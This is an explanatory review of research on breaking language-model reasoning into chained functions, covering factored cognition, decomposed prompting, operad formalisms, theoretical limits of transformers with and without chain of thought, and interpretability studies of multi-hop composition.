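# Breaking language model reasoning into chained functions, and whether this makes it cheaper and easier to interpret

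## What it means to break reasoning into chained functions

In research on large language models, decomposition means dividing a complex inference into simpler operations and passing the output of one to the next. A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Many questions people ask these models take several steps to answer. For example, to find the birth year of the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*, a model can first identify the author, John Boyne, and then find the year he was born, 1971. Researchers have argued that working in such steps can save computation or training data and make a model's reasoning easier to follow, but the fact that a question has steps doesn't guarantee either benefit.

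Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, write the example as y = g(f(x)), where x is the title, f takes a book to its author, and g takes an author to a birth year. Composition means applying one function to an input and a second function to the result. The functions f and g are called sub-functions, and the author, z = f(x), is an intermediate result, meaning the output of one sub-function that a later one needs. The interface is the information that one sub-function passes to the next. In the example it is just the author's name, which is enough unless two authors share that name. In that case g also needs the title or some other detail, and without it the year may be wrong even though f returned the right name.

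The book question is a chain because g takes f's output as its input. Other questions have parts that can be answered independently. *Operads for compositional reasoning in LLMs* (Bottman and Richardson, 2026) gives examples of both. To answer "Who was First Lady when World War 2 ended?", a model must find the date, then the President at that date, then his wife. To find how long the Titanic took to sink after it hit the iceberg, a model must look up two times, in either order or at once, and then subtract. If each sub-function is drawn as a node, the First Lady question is a line and the Titanic question is a graph with two independent branches.

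The shape affects how fast the work grows. EleutherAI, an open research group, tried both shapes on GPT-3, a model from 2020. In the nested arithmetic expressions, each extra level added one operation to the line. In the branching task, each function called the previous one twice, so the number of calls doubled with every level. Between depth 1 and depth 3, accuracy with intermediate steps fell from 66% to 17% on the nested expressions and from 22% to 0.9% on the branching functions. The model was less accurate at every depth on both tasks when it answered directly. One of the example functions in the prompts was h(x) = 5·g(x + 2) + 2·g(x + 2), which uses the same value of g twice. A procedure that treats the calculation as a tree computes that value twice, while one that stores the value and reuses it computes it once.

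In this literature, "parallel" can refer to two different methods. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods that use extra computation when a model answers, applies the word both to splitting a task into different subproblems and to sampling several complete solutions and taking the most frequent answer. The second method doesn't divide the task, since each of ten attempts at finding Boyne's birth year, for example, would address the whole question.

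### Four places where a decomposition can lie

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to next token, with nothing written in between. A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, in one generation. This requires many forward passes, each of which takes the text so far as input. An intermediate result, such as the name of a book's author, can therefore appear either inside the network during a forward pass or in the written chain of thought.

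| Where the decomposition lies | Intermediate result in the example | What the next step receives |
|---|---|---|
| The task | The author, by definition | z = f(x) and nothing else |
| The text of one generation | The words "John Boyne" in the chain of thought | Everything in the context so far, title included |
| A program of separate model calls | The output of the first call | Whatever the program passes on, perhaps only the name |
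| The network's internal computation | Activations that stand for John Boyne, if any do | The state that earlier layers leave for later ones |

When a program answers each subquestion in a separate context and then combines the answers, this is factored decomposition.

A task can decompose into steps regardless of how a model solves it, and the same task may decompose in more than one way. One of Khandelwal and Pavlick's tasks asks for the Spanish translation of a word's antonym. A model could find the antonym first (from "bogus" to "authentic" to "auténtico") or translate first and then find the antonym in Spanish. It could also go straight from the word to the answer. Similarly, if f maps a book's title to its author and g maps the author to a birth year, a printed list of titles and birth years gives the same results as g(f(x)) for every book on it, without naming any author. Language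 models use both a compositional route, through the intermediate result, and a direct route, with no detectable trace of that result.

Written steps also don't show whether the network followed those steps internally. A network could in principle compute 1971 before it writes the name "John Boyne", so researchers run separate experiments on faithfulness, the degree to which stated reasoning reflects the process that produced the answer. Conversely, a network that does compute the author internally may write only "1971". A program of separate calls specifies what passes between the calls, but what happens inside each one remains unknown. The programmer must also decide how small each step should be. In *Decomposed Prompting*, Khot, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) found that a version of GPT-3 had trouble picking out the letter at a given position in a word, so they split that call into two,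 one to list the letters with their positions and one to select an entry from the list.

This rests on an older dispute about whether compositional behaviour requires a compositional mechanism. A system behaves compositionally if it gives the answers that composing f and g would give, including for new combinations. It has a compositional mechanism if it gets those answers by computing f and then g. The printed list gives the right year for every title it contains, but it has no entry for a new novel by Boyne. A system that stores authors and birth years separately would only need to learn who wrote the novel. New combinations are therefore the better test of mechanism, though not a conclusive one, because a network may get the right year by using some other regularity in the data.

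Definitions of "compositional" differ. Under the classical principle, the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts and how they combine. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) notes that this principle is about language and doesn't specify what would make a model compositional. *Break It Down* (2023) defines compositionality by structure, requiring discrete constituent functions with some degree of modularity. According to *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), classical theorists inferred compositionality from behaviour because it explained how people generalise. The same paper argues that to decide whether a network implements a classical symbolic architecture, researchers must both examine its internals and settle the philosophical question of what would count as one. Khandelwal and Pavlick expect the compositional route to generalise better than the direct one, but they did not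 test this.

### From factored cognition to decomposed prompting

An early version of the idea had people do each step. In May 2018 Ought, a non-profit research organisation, presented a project on factored cognition. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes this as breaking learning and reasoning into "many small and mostly independent tasks". A person received a question in a workspace and could take notes, reply, or ask sub-questions, each of which went to somebody else. Each person would spend no more than, say, fifteen minutes, and only questions, answers and pointers to longer documents passed between workspaces, so nobody could build up unrecorded understanding. Ought wanted to help with AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. If a system learned from records of this work, any bad outcome would have to result from a sequence of steps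 that people had endorsed. Ought called this far from a guarantee, but a better starting point than supervising results alone.

Ought expected the full process to take a lot of work, because giving every worker helpers, and those helpers their own helpers, produces a tree whose size grows as 2ⁿ after n rounds. One remedy was to store each action and reuse it whenever an identical context came up again. A more ambitious one came from Paul Christiano's proposal for iterated amplification and distillation, which trains a fast model to imitate the whole tree's answers, then builds the next tree from copies of that model. This saves work, but the model reproduces only the tree's answers and not the visible steps of reasoning, so people would need other tools to verify it, as Ought acknowledges in its later notes on the talk. In those notes, Ought also redefines factored cognition as the research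 question of whether and how complex cognitive tasks can be split into small, meaningful pieces, rather than as an approach to alignment on its own.

In 2022 three methods got language models to break problems into steps through prompting alone, by putting worked examples in the input. The methods date from the GPT-3 generation, and their scores are out of date. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote out the intermediate steps in a handful of examples, and large models then produced similar steps on new problems. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, separated planning from solving. The model first lists easier subproblems and then answers them in order, with the earlier answers added to each new prompt.

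Khot and colleagues came closest to a conventional computer program. In decomposed prompting, a language model acting as the decomposer writes a sub-question and names the function, or handler, that should answer it. A controller sends the sub-question to that handler and returns the answer to the decomposer, which then writes the next one. To find the first letters of the words in "Jack Ryan", the system calls one handler to split the string into words, another to take the first letter of each, and a third to join them into "J R". A handler can be a prompt with its own examples, another decomposer, or ordinary software such as a search engine. Khot and colleagues compare the handlers to a software library, in which programmers can debug a function in isolation, replace it, or share it between tasks.

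### The operad formalism

These methods were introduced without a shared account of what makes a decomposition correct. Bottman and Richardson propose one based on operads, mathematical structures that describe operations with any number of inputs and one output. If f has k inputs and g has ℓ, plugging the output of g into one input of f gives an operation with k + ℓ − 1 inputs. When several operations are combined this way, the result does not depend on which pair is joined first. In their "questions operad", the operations are question templates with blanks. Plugging "Who wrote –?" into "When was – born?" gives "When was the author of – born?", which has one blank. Each blank can carry a type, such as person or time, so that a date cannot go where a person belongs. The model is defined separately, as a way of turning a template and the values in its blanks into an answer. The way the model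 substitutes sub-answers should then mirror the way the templates compose.

This separation gives a test that needs no answer key. A model should give the same final answer whether it answers the composed question whole or its parts in turn. The three steps of the First Lady question can be merged or kept apart in four ways. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, answered "Eleanor Roosevelt" when it took the question whole and "Bess Truman" the other three ways. In *Operadic consistency*, Bottman, Liu and Richardson (2026) ran the two-step version on twelve models and four sets of multi-step questions, and the models whose answers agreed more often were also more accurate (correlations of 0.86 to 0.94). A model can still be wrong both ways, and agreement is not evidence of how the network reached its answer. The formalism's compositions are also trees, in which each output fills a single blank,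 so it can't directly express reusing one stored result in two later steps.

### What the two benefits would have to mean

The prompting methods were not designed to save computation. Wei and colleagues list as an advantage that a chain of thought lets a model use more computation on problems with more steps, and Yang and colleagues describe their whole field as using more computation to gain accuracy. Anyone who claims that a method is efficient therefore has to state which quantity it saves and compare methods at equal accuracy.

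"Cheaper" might mean using fewer tokens, counting everything that all the calls read and write. It might also mean less delay. Looking up the two Titanic times simultaneously uses as many tokens as looking them up in turn but takes less time. The book question can't be sped up this way because each step depends on the one before. Or "cheaper" might mean using less expensive models. A small model or a library catalogue can find the author of a book, so the bill may fall even if the token count rises. Reusing answers can contribute to any of these savings if the same sub-question comes up again.

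The remaining possible saving is in training examples. If a system has to learn the birth year of the author of each of 1,000 books, and the books have 200 authors between them, going directly from title to birth year takes 1,000 facts, while going through the author takes 1,200. But if it must learn five facts about each author instead of one, the direct route needs 5,000 and the composed route needs 1,000 + 5 × 200 = 2,000. The saving comes from several functions sharing one intermediate result. The best-known early evidence is Zhou and colleagues' result on SCAN, a benchmark that translates commands such as "look thrice after jump" into sequences of actions. Least-to-most prompting reached 99.7% on commands with longer action sequences than those in the training set, against 16.2% for chain of thought. The researchers report that it used just 14 examples, where specialised systems trained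 on more than 15,000. The prompt for the decomposition stage contained another eight examples, and the researchers had chosen the 14 to cover the full meaning of the command language. The result shows how few examples a pretrained model needs once someone who understands the task has broken it into parts.

"Interpretable" is also used loosely. Zhou and colleagues describe chain-of-thought prompting as "fully interpretable". Wei and colleagues more cautiously call the chain a window that suggests how the model might have reached its answer, and say that fully characterising the underlying computation remains an open question. A step may be readable, meaning that a person can tell what it asserts. It may have caused the answer, which one can test by replacing "John Boyne" with "Jane Austen" and seeing whether the birth year changes to 1775. Or it may be checkable, as when a librarian confirms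 the author without trusting the model. A step can be readable and true without having influenced the answer, which may have been determined by activations that people can't read. In a chain of thought, the book's title stays in the context, so the model can ignore the substituted name and still produce 1971. A separate call that receives only "Jane Austen" has no title to fall back on, but separating the calls still doesn't explain how the first one arrived at Boyne.

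## Why intermediate results let a transformer solve more

To answer the book question compositionally, a model needs John Boyne's name before it can find the right year. Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer has several attention heads. For each position in the text, each head takes a weighted average of information from the positions it can access, using its own weights. A small network then processes the result at each position. A layer handles all positions at once, so a forward pass can do a lot of work in parallel. But each layer can only use results from the layers below it, so the number of layers limits how many operations the pass can do in sequence.

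Writing an intermediate result avoids this limit. Once the model has written "John Boyne", the name enters the bottom layer like any other token, and all the layers can work on it again. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero. Since 2023, theorists have worked out what a transformer can't do in one pass, whatever its weights, and how much it gains from each additional written step.

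### One layer and two functions

The simplest case is a single layer that has to apply two functions. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, consider a prompt that lists facts such as "the mother of John is Helen" and "Helen is a doctor", then asks for the profession of John's mother. Here f maps each person to a mother and g maps each person to a profession, and each function has n possible inputs and n possible outputs. The layer has H attention heads, each of which produces d numbers with p bits of precision. Peng and colleagues prove that if

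H(d + 1)p < n log n,

with logarithms in base 2, no choice of weights lets the layer answer all such questions correctly. With R = n log n − H(d + 1)p, the layer gets a random question about random functions wrong with probability at least R/(3n log n).

The proof replaces the layer with three people. Faye knows f, Grace knows g, and Xavier wants to find g(f(x)). All three know x, which is John. Faye and Grace can each send Xavier a message, but they can't talk to each other. Faye's messages are free, so she simply sends "Helen". Grace doesn't know whom Faye has named, so her message has to let Xavier look up any of the n people. There are nⁿ possible functions g, and singling one out takes log(nⁿ) = n log n bits. If Grace sends fewer, at least two different functions lead to the same message. Those two functions disagree about somebody, and if that somebody is John's mother, Xavier can't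 tell which profession is right. (Peng and colleagues use the letters f and g the other way round, so in their paper Faye and Grace swap places.)

A layer of attention is limited in the same way as Xavier. Its output at the token "John" is a weighted average over all the facts, and the weight of each fact depends only on that fact and on "John". The weight can't depend on "Helen", because the layer hasn't retrieved that name yet. Grace can therefore compute her facts' share of the average without knowing f. For each head, she sends d numbers for the numerator and one for the denominator, or H(d + 1)p bits in total. Everything the layer can use about n professions has to fit into those bits. A second layer, or a model that had already written "Helen", could avoid this limit by using the name to give nearly all the weight to the one fact about her.

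The theorem describes d as the embedding dimension, but the paper's definitions use a capital D for that and d for the output of a single head. The proof's bit count only works with the single-head meaning. For a layer with 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, Grace's message is 32 × 129 × 16 = 66,048 bits. With 4,096 people, n log n is only 49,152, so the theorem doesn't apply. With 8,192 people it is 106,496, so R is 40,448 and the layer must get at least 12.7% of random questions wrong. The theorem starts to apply at about 5,300 people. If d were the full embedding, which would be 4,096 numbers if the heads divide it equally, that point would move to about 124,000. The theorem's lower bound on the error rate stays below one third however large n becomes.

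The theorem applies to more than function composition. Peng and colleagues point out that the inner function hardly matters, since the proof simply gives Xavier its value. The same argument covers a plain lookup, such as a long list of birthplaces followed by "where was Einstein born?", if the model has to produce the answer at the last token. That token isn't "Einstein", so the layer can't yet use his name to look up his birthplace from that position. In both cases, a layer can't use information it has just retrieved to look up something else.

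Peng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from softmax, the formula that turns attention scores into weights. But *Limits of Deep Learning* (Zubić, Soldá and colleagues, 2024) applies the three-player argument to state-space models, which carry a fixed-size state through the text instead of using softmax attention. In these models, the message about the outer function takes (d² + d)p bits, where d is the size of the state, and the same bound on errors follows. A model can therefore have the bottleneck without softmax, though softmax may make it tighter.

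### More layers and longer chains

Real models have many layers, and lower bounds for them are much harder to prove. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved the first that doesn't rely on an unproven conjecture. Their task is a chain of L functions, where each step after the first takes the previous result and a new piece of the query, as in i₂ = f₂(w₂, i₁). The prompt lists the functions from last to first, followed by the query. In a decoder, the kind of transformer that generates text, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. The positions that describe the last function therefore have no access to the query or any of the earlier results, so the model can't compute the answer there in advance.

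For a prompt of n tokens, Chen and colleagues prove that a decoder with L layers can't solve the task if Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L)). So for any fixed number of layers L, the network size has to grow as some power of n. With L + 1 layers, it only has to grow as a power of log n, and the same is true of a single layer that writes L intermediate results. This difference is the exponential advantage of chain of thought, since a power of log n grows far more slowly than a power of n. For a prompt of a million tokens, log n is only about 20.

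However, the formula can't be used to make predictions about actual models. In the example above, Hdp is 65,536, or 2¹⁶. For two such layers the exponent is 1/256, so the theorem only applies to prompts of at least 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ tokens, a number with 1,234 digits. Shorter prompts could still be hard, since the proof may be too weak to cover them. Chen and colleagues do show that the gap exists, and that one extra layer or a few written steps can close it.

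Peng and colleagues conclude that a single layer needs on the order of √(n/(Hdp)) written steps to solve a chain of functions, which limits how many intermediate results a chain of thought can skip. Their argument uses pointer chasing, a classic problem in which Alice knows one function and Bob another. Alice applies her function to a starting value and sends Bob the result, he applies his function to that, and so on. If they take turns this way, each message needs only log n bits. If they have one round fewer than the chain requires, or if Bob has to go first, they need exponentially more bits. A single layer that solved the chain in R written steps would give Alice and Bob a method with 2R rounds and 2RH(d + 1)p bits, so too small an R would contradict the known bounds on pointer chasing.

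The paper presents this as a limit on chain of thought. But its proof sets the number of functions in the chain to √(n/(Hdp))/100, which is the same as the minimum number of written steps, up to a constant. The proof therefore rules out finishing in far fewer written steps than there are functions, and most people would have expected to need one step per function. With that constant and the layer in the example, the domain would have to exceed 655 million items before the chain contained one function.

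### What each additional step adds

Another group of results compares transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is the number of operations that have to happen in sequence. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates with any number of inputs. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) reports that a transformer that writes no intermediate steps stays within TC⁰ if its numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input length. If the precision is constant, it can't even use the equivalent of majority gates. Nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, so many claims that a transformer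 "cannot" do something in one pass depend on conjectures that most complexity theorists believe.

In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied how transformers evaluate arithmetic expressions and solve systems of linear equations, using whole numbers modulo a prime so that each number is one token. Assuming that TC⁰ differs from NC¹, a class that allows depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length, they prove that no transformer of fixed depth and polynomial size can answer all such problems directly. If the transformer writes out its working, five layers with five heads each are enough for arithmetic of any length, and the hidden size doesn't have to grow. Each written line carries out one operation and copies the rest, as when (2 + 3) × 4 becomes 5 × 4 and then 20. Feng and colleagues stress that the difficulty comes from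 how much of the computation has to happen in order, rather than from the total amount.

They prove a similar result for a broad class of dynamic programming problems, in which an algorithm solves each overlapping subproblem once and reuses the answer. One example is computing edit distance, the smallest number of changes that turn one string into another. The chain of thought serves as the table of stored answers, which later steps can read as often as needed.

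The number of steps a transformer writes greatly affects what it can solve. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that a transformer that writes t(n) tokens on an input of length n can imitate t(n) steps of a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer. The tokens record what the machine did, and the transformer uses attention to find the last symbol the machine left at its current location. The table combines these results with those of Li and colleagues.

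| Written steps for an input of length n | Steps when n = 1,000 | What a transformer of fixed depth can then solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰, such as addition modulo 7 |
| Proportional to log n | About 10 | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to n | 1,000 | Among others, everything a machine with finitely many states can recognise |
| Proportional to n² | 1,000,000 | Among others, whether one point in a directed network can be reached from another |
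| Any fixed power of n | Depends on the power | Exactly the problems in P |

A logarithmic number of steps gains nothing because a circuit can try every possible chain at once and keep the one in which each token follows correctly from those before it. With two symbols, for example, a chain of ten tokens can take only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different values. The circuit needs to be much larger to do this, so a short chain can still help a network of a given size. Merrill and Sabharwal think running a large model for a polynomial number of forward passes is likely to be impractical. Their constructions also use a modified form of normalisation and idealised attention, which spreads its weight equally over the positions it selects. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that softmax attention can also simulate any Turing machine, given unlimited steps.

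Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) showed in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that even a slightly larger step budget lets a transformer solve more problems. For a budget of r(n) steps, where r(n) is at least n, and every ε > 0, some problem can be solved in r(n)^(1+ε) steps but not in r(n). For example, some problem can be solved in n^1.01 steps but not in n. Earlier comparisons with Turing machines could only separate n steps from n⁹. The new proof pads inputs with blank symbols to show that if a slightly larger budget never helped, a much larger one wouldn't either, which would contradict the earlier separation. The proof doesn't rely on any unproven conjecture, but it doesn't identify a useful problem that requires the extra steps.

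### Experiments on written results

Li and colleagues prove that a transformer can reproduce any circuit with T gates by writing T steps. For each gate, attention fetches the two input values, the layer's small network computes the output, and the model writes that output as one token for later gates to use. The value itself has to appear in the text. Li and colleagues use this to explain why, in a test by Wei and colleagues, a model that wrote a row of dots in place of its reasoning did no better than when it answered directly.

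Li and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch. In one task, the model had to combine a series of rearrangements of five objects, a problem that lies outside TC⁰ if the usual conjecture holds. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, which is what guessing would give. With them, even shallow models did well. A chain of thought also gives the model more to learn from, because every partial result is an extra training label. To test whether this explained the improvement, they trained other models to predict the same partial results at earlier positions without reading them back. These models still didn't solve the task well. Models trained this way could handle moderate lengths on addition modulo 7, which doesn't need long sequences of operations. The comparison supports the view that the improvement comes from reading results back. However, Li and colleagues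 supplied a correct chain and scored the written-step models on predicting each of its tokens, rather than having the models generate the whole chain.

Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) tested which tokens in a model's written working matter for the answer in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small open pretrained model, to multiply long numbers and to find the path with the largest sum through a grid of numbers. The models did about as well when the researchers deleted the words from the working, leaving only numbers and symbols. When they replaced a written number with another, later steps usually changed to match. This was less reliable in multiplication, where the model sometimes ignored the working for easy steps such as multiplying by 1.

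Zhu and colleagues then compressed the intermediate results. Packing each one into a single vector, which no person could read, barely affected multiplication, though accuracy fell by 9% on one size of grid. When they merged neighbouring results on a five-by-five grid, the model had to carry out up to three compare-and-add operations between vectors, and its accuracy on values of more than two digits dropped to nearly zero. This fits well with the theory that a model can do only a limited amount of sequential work between stored results.

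The vectors also show that the stored results don't need to be words. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reviews work on looped transformers, which send their activations through the same layers repeatedly without writing anything. Looped transformers can perform any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, in the same number of iterations. So the power gained from intermediate results is no reason to expect that people will be able to read the steps.

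### How far the theorems reach

The bounds on composition apply to functions that the network sees for the first time in the prompt. In the book question, however, a model may have learned during training who wrote the book and when he was born. Peng and colleagues place no limit on how complicated the function that combines the heads' outputs can be, so even a single layer could contain a complete table matching titles to authors' birth years, and Grace would have nothing to send. The n log n bound therefore can't explain why a model fails to combine two facts stored in its weights.

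The bound also assumes that the facts have no pattern. If everyone on the list were a doctor, Grace could say so in a few bits. Peng and colleagues note that for less random functions, the amount of information in the function replaces n log n in the bound. Real facts about people and places have many regularities, so a layer could often need only a smaller message than the theorem requires.

The theorems also don't explain why large models make mistakes on short chains. Peng and colleagues give anecdotal examples of language models going wrong with small lists of facts, and they suspect that the weakness of one layer extends to many. But Chen and colleagues show by construction that three layers of modest size can handle a chain of two functions, and current models have dozens of layers. The results on TC⁰ and P concern chains that get longer as the input does, while a two-step question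 has two steps however long the prompt is. Current models have the capacity to answer such a question in one pass, so any mistake probably comes from what the model has learned.

The impossibility proofs apply to trained models as long as their assumptions hold, because no training method can find weights that don't exist. The positive results show that suitable weights exist but don't guarantee that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal, Li and colleagues, and Feng and colleagues construct the weights by hand, and Li and colleagues allow a different network for every input length. Training may never reach such a solution, or it may settle on a direct route that fits the examples equally well.

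Experiments give some evidence that transformers can learn to use intermediate results. Feng and colleagues trained transformers on arithmetic, linear equations and two dynamic programming problems. Models that answered directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, while models trained on worked solutions learned to write them out, even for inputs longer than any in training. But like Li and colleagues, they chose the steps and supplied correct examples. A model trained only on questions and final answers would have to discover the useful intermediate results itself, which makes learning harder even when the same weights would solve the problem.

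## Whether a model computes the intermediate result internally

A transformer with dozens of layers has enough of them to find John Boyne and then his birth year in a single forward pass, but it may have learned some other way to reach 1971. In a study released in October 2025 and revised in May 2026, Khandelwal and Pavlick measured how often trained models that know two facts fail to combine them, then looked inside the network for the intermediate result. Each fact retrieval in such a question is called a hop, so the book question has two.

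### The compositionality gap

Khandelwal and Pavlick built 18 tasks of the form g(f(x)). Besides the book and antonym tasks, these include going from a park to the capital of its country, from a product to the chief executive of the company that makes it, and from a number x to 2(x + 10). In another task, the model has to name the colour 120° around the colour wheel from a given colour. Each prompt contains ten pairs of inputs and outputs, followed by a new input. In the book task, the model sees ten titles, each paired with a year, and the prompt doesn't mention authors or births. The researchers usually left out descriptions of the task because they could push the model towards the compositional route.

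The researchers tested each hop, f and g, and their composition separately on each example. The compositionality gap is the share of examples where a model gets the combined question wrong, out of those where it gets every hop right. If a model knows who wrote each of 100 books and when each writer was born, but can give the writer's birth year from the title for only 60 of the books, the gap is 40%. For tasks that also work in the other order, such as the antonym task, an example counted only if the model got the hops in both orders right.

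Press and colleagues first documented the gap in 2022, using two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. Larger GPT-3 models got better at the single hops, but the gap didn't shrink. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that it shrinks in newer models but doesn't disappear. The table gives their results on four tasks with 100 examples each. "B" stands for billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

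| Models compared | Gap in the first | Gap in the second |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B and 405B | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1B and 32B | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

The improvement with size slows as models grow, and the instruction-tuned 405B version of Llama 3 did no better than the 70B model. The reasoning models could write up to 2,000 tokens before answering. A model that has written "John Boyne" has only one hop left, so their smaller gaps are little evidence of internal composition. Khandelwal and Pavlick also caution that o4-mini is proprietary and can use external tools, so the cause of its improvement is hard to identify. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

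Some of the gap may come from the prompts. A model that sees only pairs such as 699 and 1418 has to work out the rule before it can apply it, and a rule with two steps is harder to guess. A year after a book title can also be mistaken for its publication date. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added instructions such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap shrank faster as models got larger, and Llama 3 70B came much closer to closing it, but a clear gap remained overall.

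Models also show a gap on questions in ordinary English. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorted questions by whether a model got the whole question and each of its hops right. The counts imply that Llama 3 8B had a gap of 41% on two-hop questions and 59% on both three-hop and four-hop questions. GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, had gaps of 56%, 73% and 81% on two-hop, three-hop and four-hop questions.

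Comparisons between models need care, because a larger model knows more facts, so its gap is measured on more obscure books and authors. A small gap also isn't evidence of composition, since a model that had memorised a list of titles and birth years would have no gap.

### The logit lens

To find out how a model reached a correct answer, Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens, a technique that the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. At each position in the text, a transformer maintains a vector called the residual stream. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by a fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest score is the model's top prediction for the next token.

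The logit lens applies this last step early. A researcher takes the vector after, say, layer 15, skips the remaining layers, and applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to get a ranking of the whole vocabulary. If "authentic" ranks first when the task is to give the Spanish antonym of "bogus", the vector already contains something that the model's output step would turn into "authentic". Repeating this at every layer shows where each word rises and falls in the ranking.

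Khandelwal and Pavlick score each word by its reciprocal rank, which is 1 for first place, 0.5 for second and 0.1 for tenth. At each layer, they take the highest score across the positions from the input to the point where the answer begins. The highest score across all layers measures how strongly the intermediate result appears. They look only for each word's first token, because the lens ranks single tokens. They drop examples where two of the words start with the same token, as "modern" and "moderno" do.

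### Compositional and direct routes

The main analysis covers Llama 3 3B on examples where the model got both hops and the composition right. It excludes six tasks that had fewer than ten such examples, leaving twelve. The antonym-then-Spanish task shows the compositional route, because the English antonym became clearly readable before the Spanish word did. The task that goes from a film to its director's birth year shows the direct route, because the director's name didn't become readable at any layer before the year appeared.

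In 82% of examples, the intermediate result ranked either high or low, with a best reciprocal rank of at least 0.5 or below 0.1. The pattern can differ even between tasks with the same arithmetic structure. For instance, adding 10 to a number and doubling it produced a different pattern from adding 100 and doubling it.

Across tasks, how strongly the intermediate result showed up inside the model was only weakly related to accuracy, with a straight-line relation accounting for 22% of the variation (r² = 0.22). When the researchers pooled all the tasks, the intermediate result appeared weaker in wrong answers than in right ones, but they attributed this mainly to the mix of tasks. Within single tasks, it was often plainly readable even when the final answer was wrong, so a model can retrieve the intermediate result and still fail to use it correctly.

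The geometry of the model's token vectors was a better predictor of whether it computed the intermediate result. Each token has an embedding vector for when the model reads it and another vector, in the unembedding matrix, for when the model produces it. For some tasks, adding the same fixed vector to every input's embedding, an operation called a translation, gives a vector close to that of the right output. Khandelwal and Pavlick fitted the best translation for each task on 100 examples and measured how well it pointed towards the right output on the rest. The intermediate result was fainter in tasks where the translation fit better, with an r² of 0.65. The relation held in all the models they tested, with an average r² of 0.66. Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that training leaves some compositions stored as if they were single functions, and that models compute f and then g for the others.

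The evidence for this idea is thin. The correlation for Llama 3 3B uses twelve tasks, three of which differ only in the language of the translation. The best-fitting translation vector is the average difference between outputs and inputs, so a task can also score well because its outputs are all alike. Directors' birth years could be such a case, since a vector pointing towards twentieth-century years would come fairly close for most films. When Khandelwal and Pavlick used another method to read the layers, r² fell to 0.30. They think this may only mean that the logit lens is better suited to finding these signals.

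An earlier study also found that models use intermediate results much more on some kinds of question than on others. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested LLaMA 2 on 45,595 prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". To test the first hop, from the song to its singer, they replaced a different song title in the prompt with "Superstition" and checked whether the logit-lens score for Stevie Wonder rose. At the best layer, the score rose for 71% of prompts in the 7B model and 78% in the 70B model, compared with 50% expected by chance.

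To test the second hop, Yang and colleagues adjusted the network's activations to make "Stevie Wonder" score higher, then checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to those it made for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". They did for 64% of prompts in the 7B model and 61% in the 70B model, so the larger model did no better. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is why the gap didn't shrink in GPT-3. Both tests succeeded on at most 46% of prompts in the 7B model, against 25% by chance, although up to 23% of the question types showed strong evidence of both hops. Their test counts only the direction of each change, so a tiny shift towards the right prediction counts as much as a large one.

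### Whether the hops follow the order of the layers

If a model uses the compositional route in one forward pass, the intermediate result must be available before the layers that apply g. In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Biran and colleagues found the first hop in early layers and the second in later ones, at different positions in the text. They attributed some failures to the model finding the singer too late, when too few layers may remain to look up his mother. To test this, they copied vectors from later layers into earlier layers of the same model so that the network could process them again. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that this corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers.

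Liu and colleagues tested whether the order holds for longer chains. They used Patchscopes, which reads a vector by having the model describe it. The researcher writes a separate prompt that lists names, such as Syria and Leonardo DiCaprio, with short descriptions, and ends with a placeholder. The researcher then replaces the placeholder's vector with the vector from the original question, and the model continues the text. If the continuation mentions Texas, the vector probably held information about it.

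When Llama 3 8B answered a question correctly, the final answer was often readable at an earlier layer than the first intermediate result. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion, and it was more common in longer chains.

| Hops in the question | Questions where both were readable | Share where the final answer appeared first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 258 | 37% |
| 3 | 185 | 46% |
| 4 | 116 | 70% |

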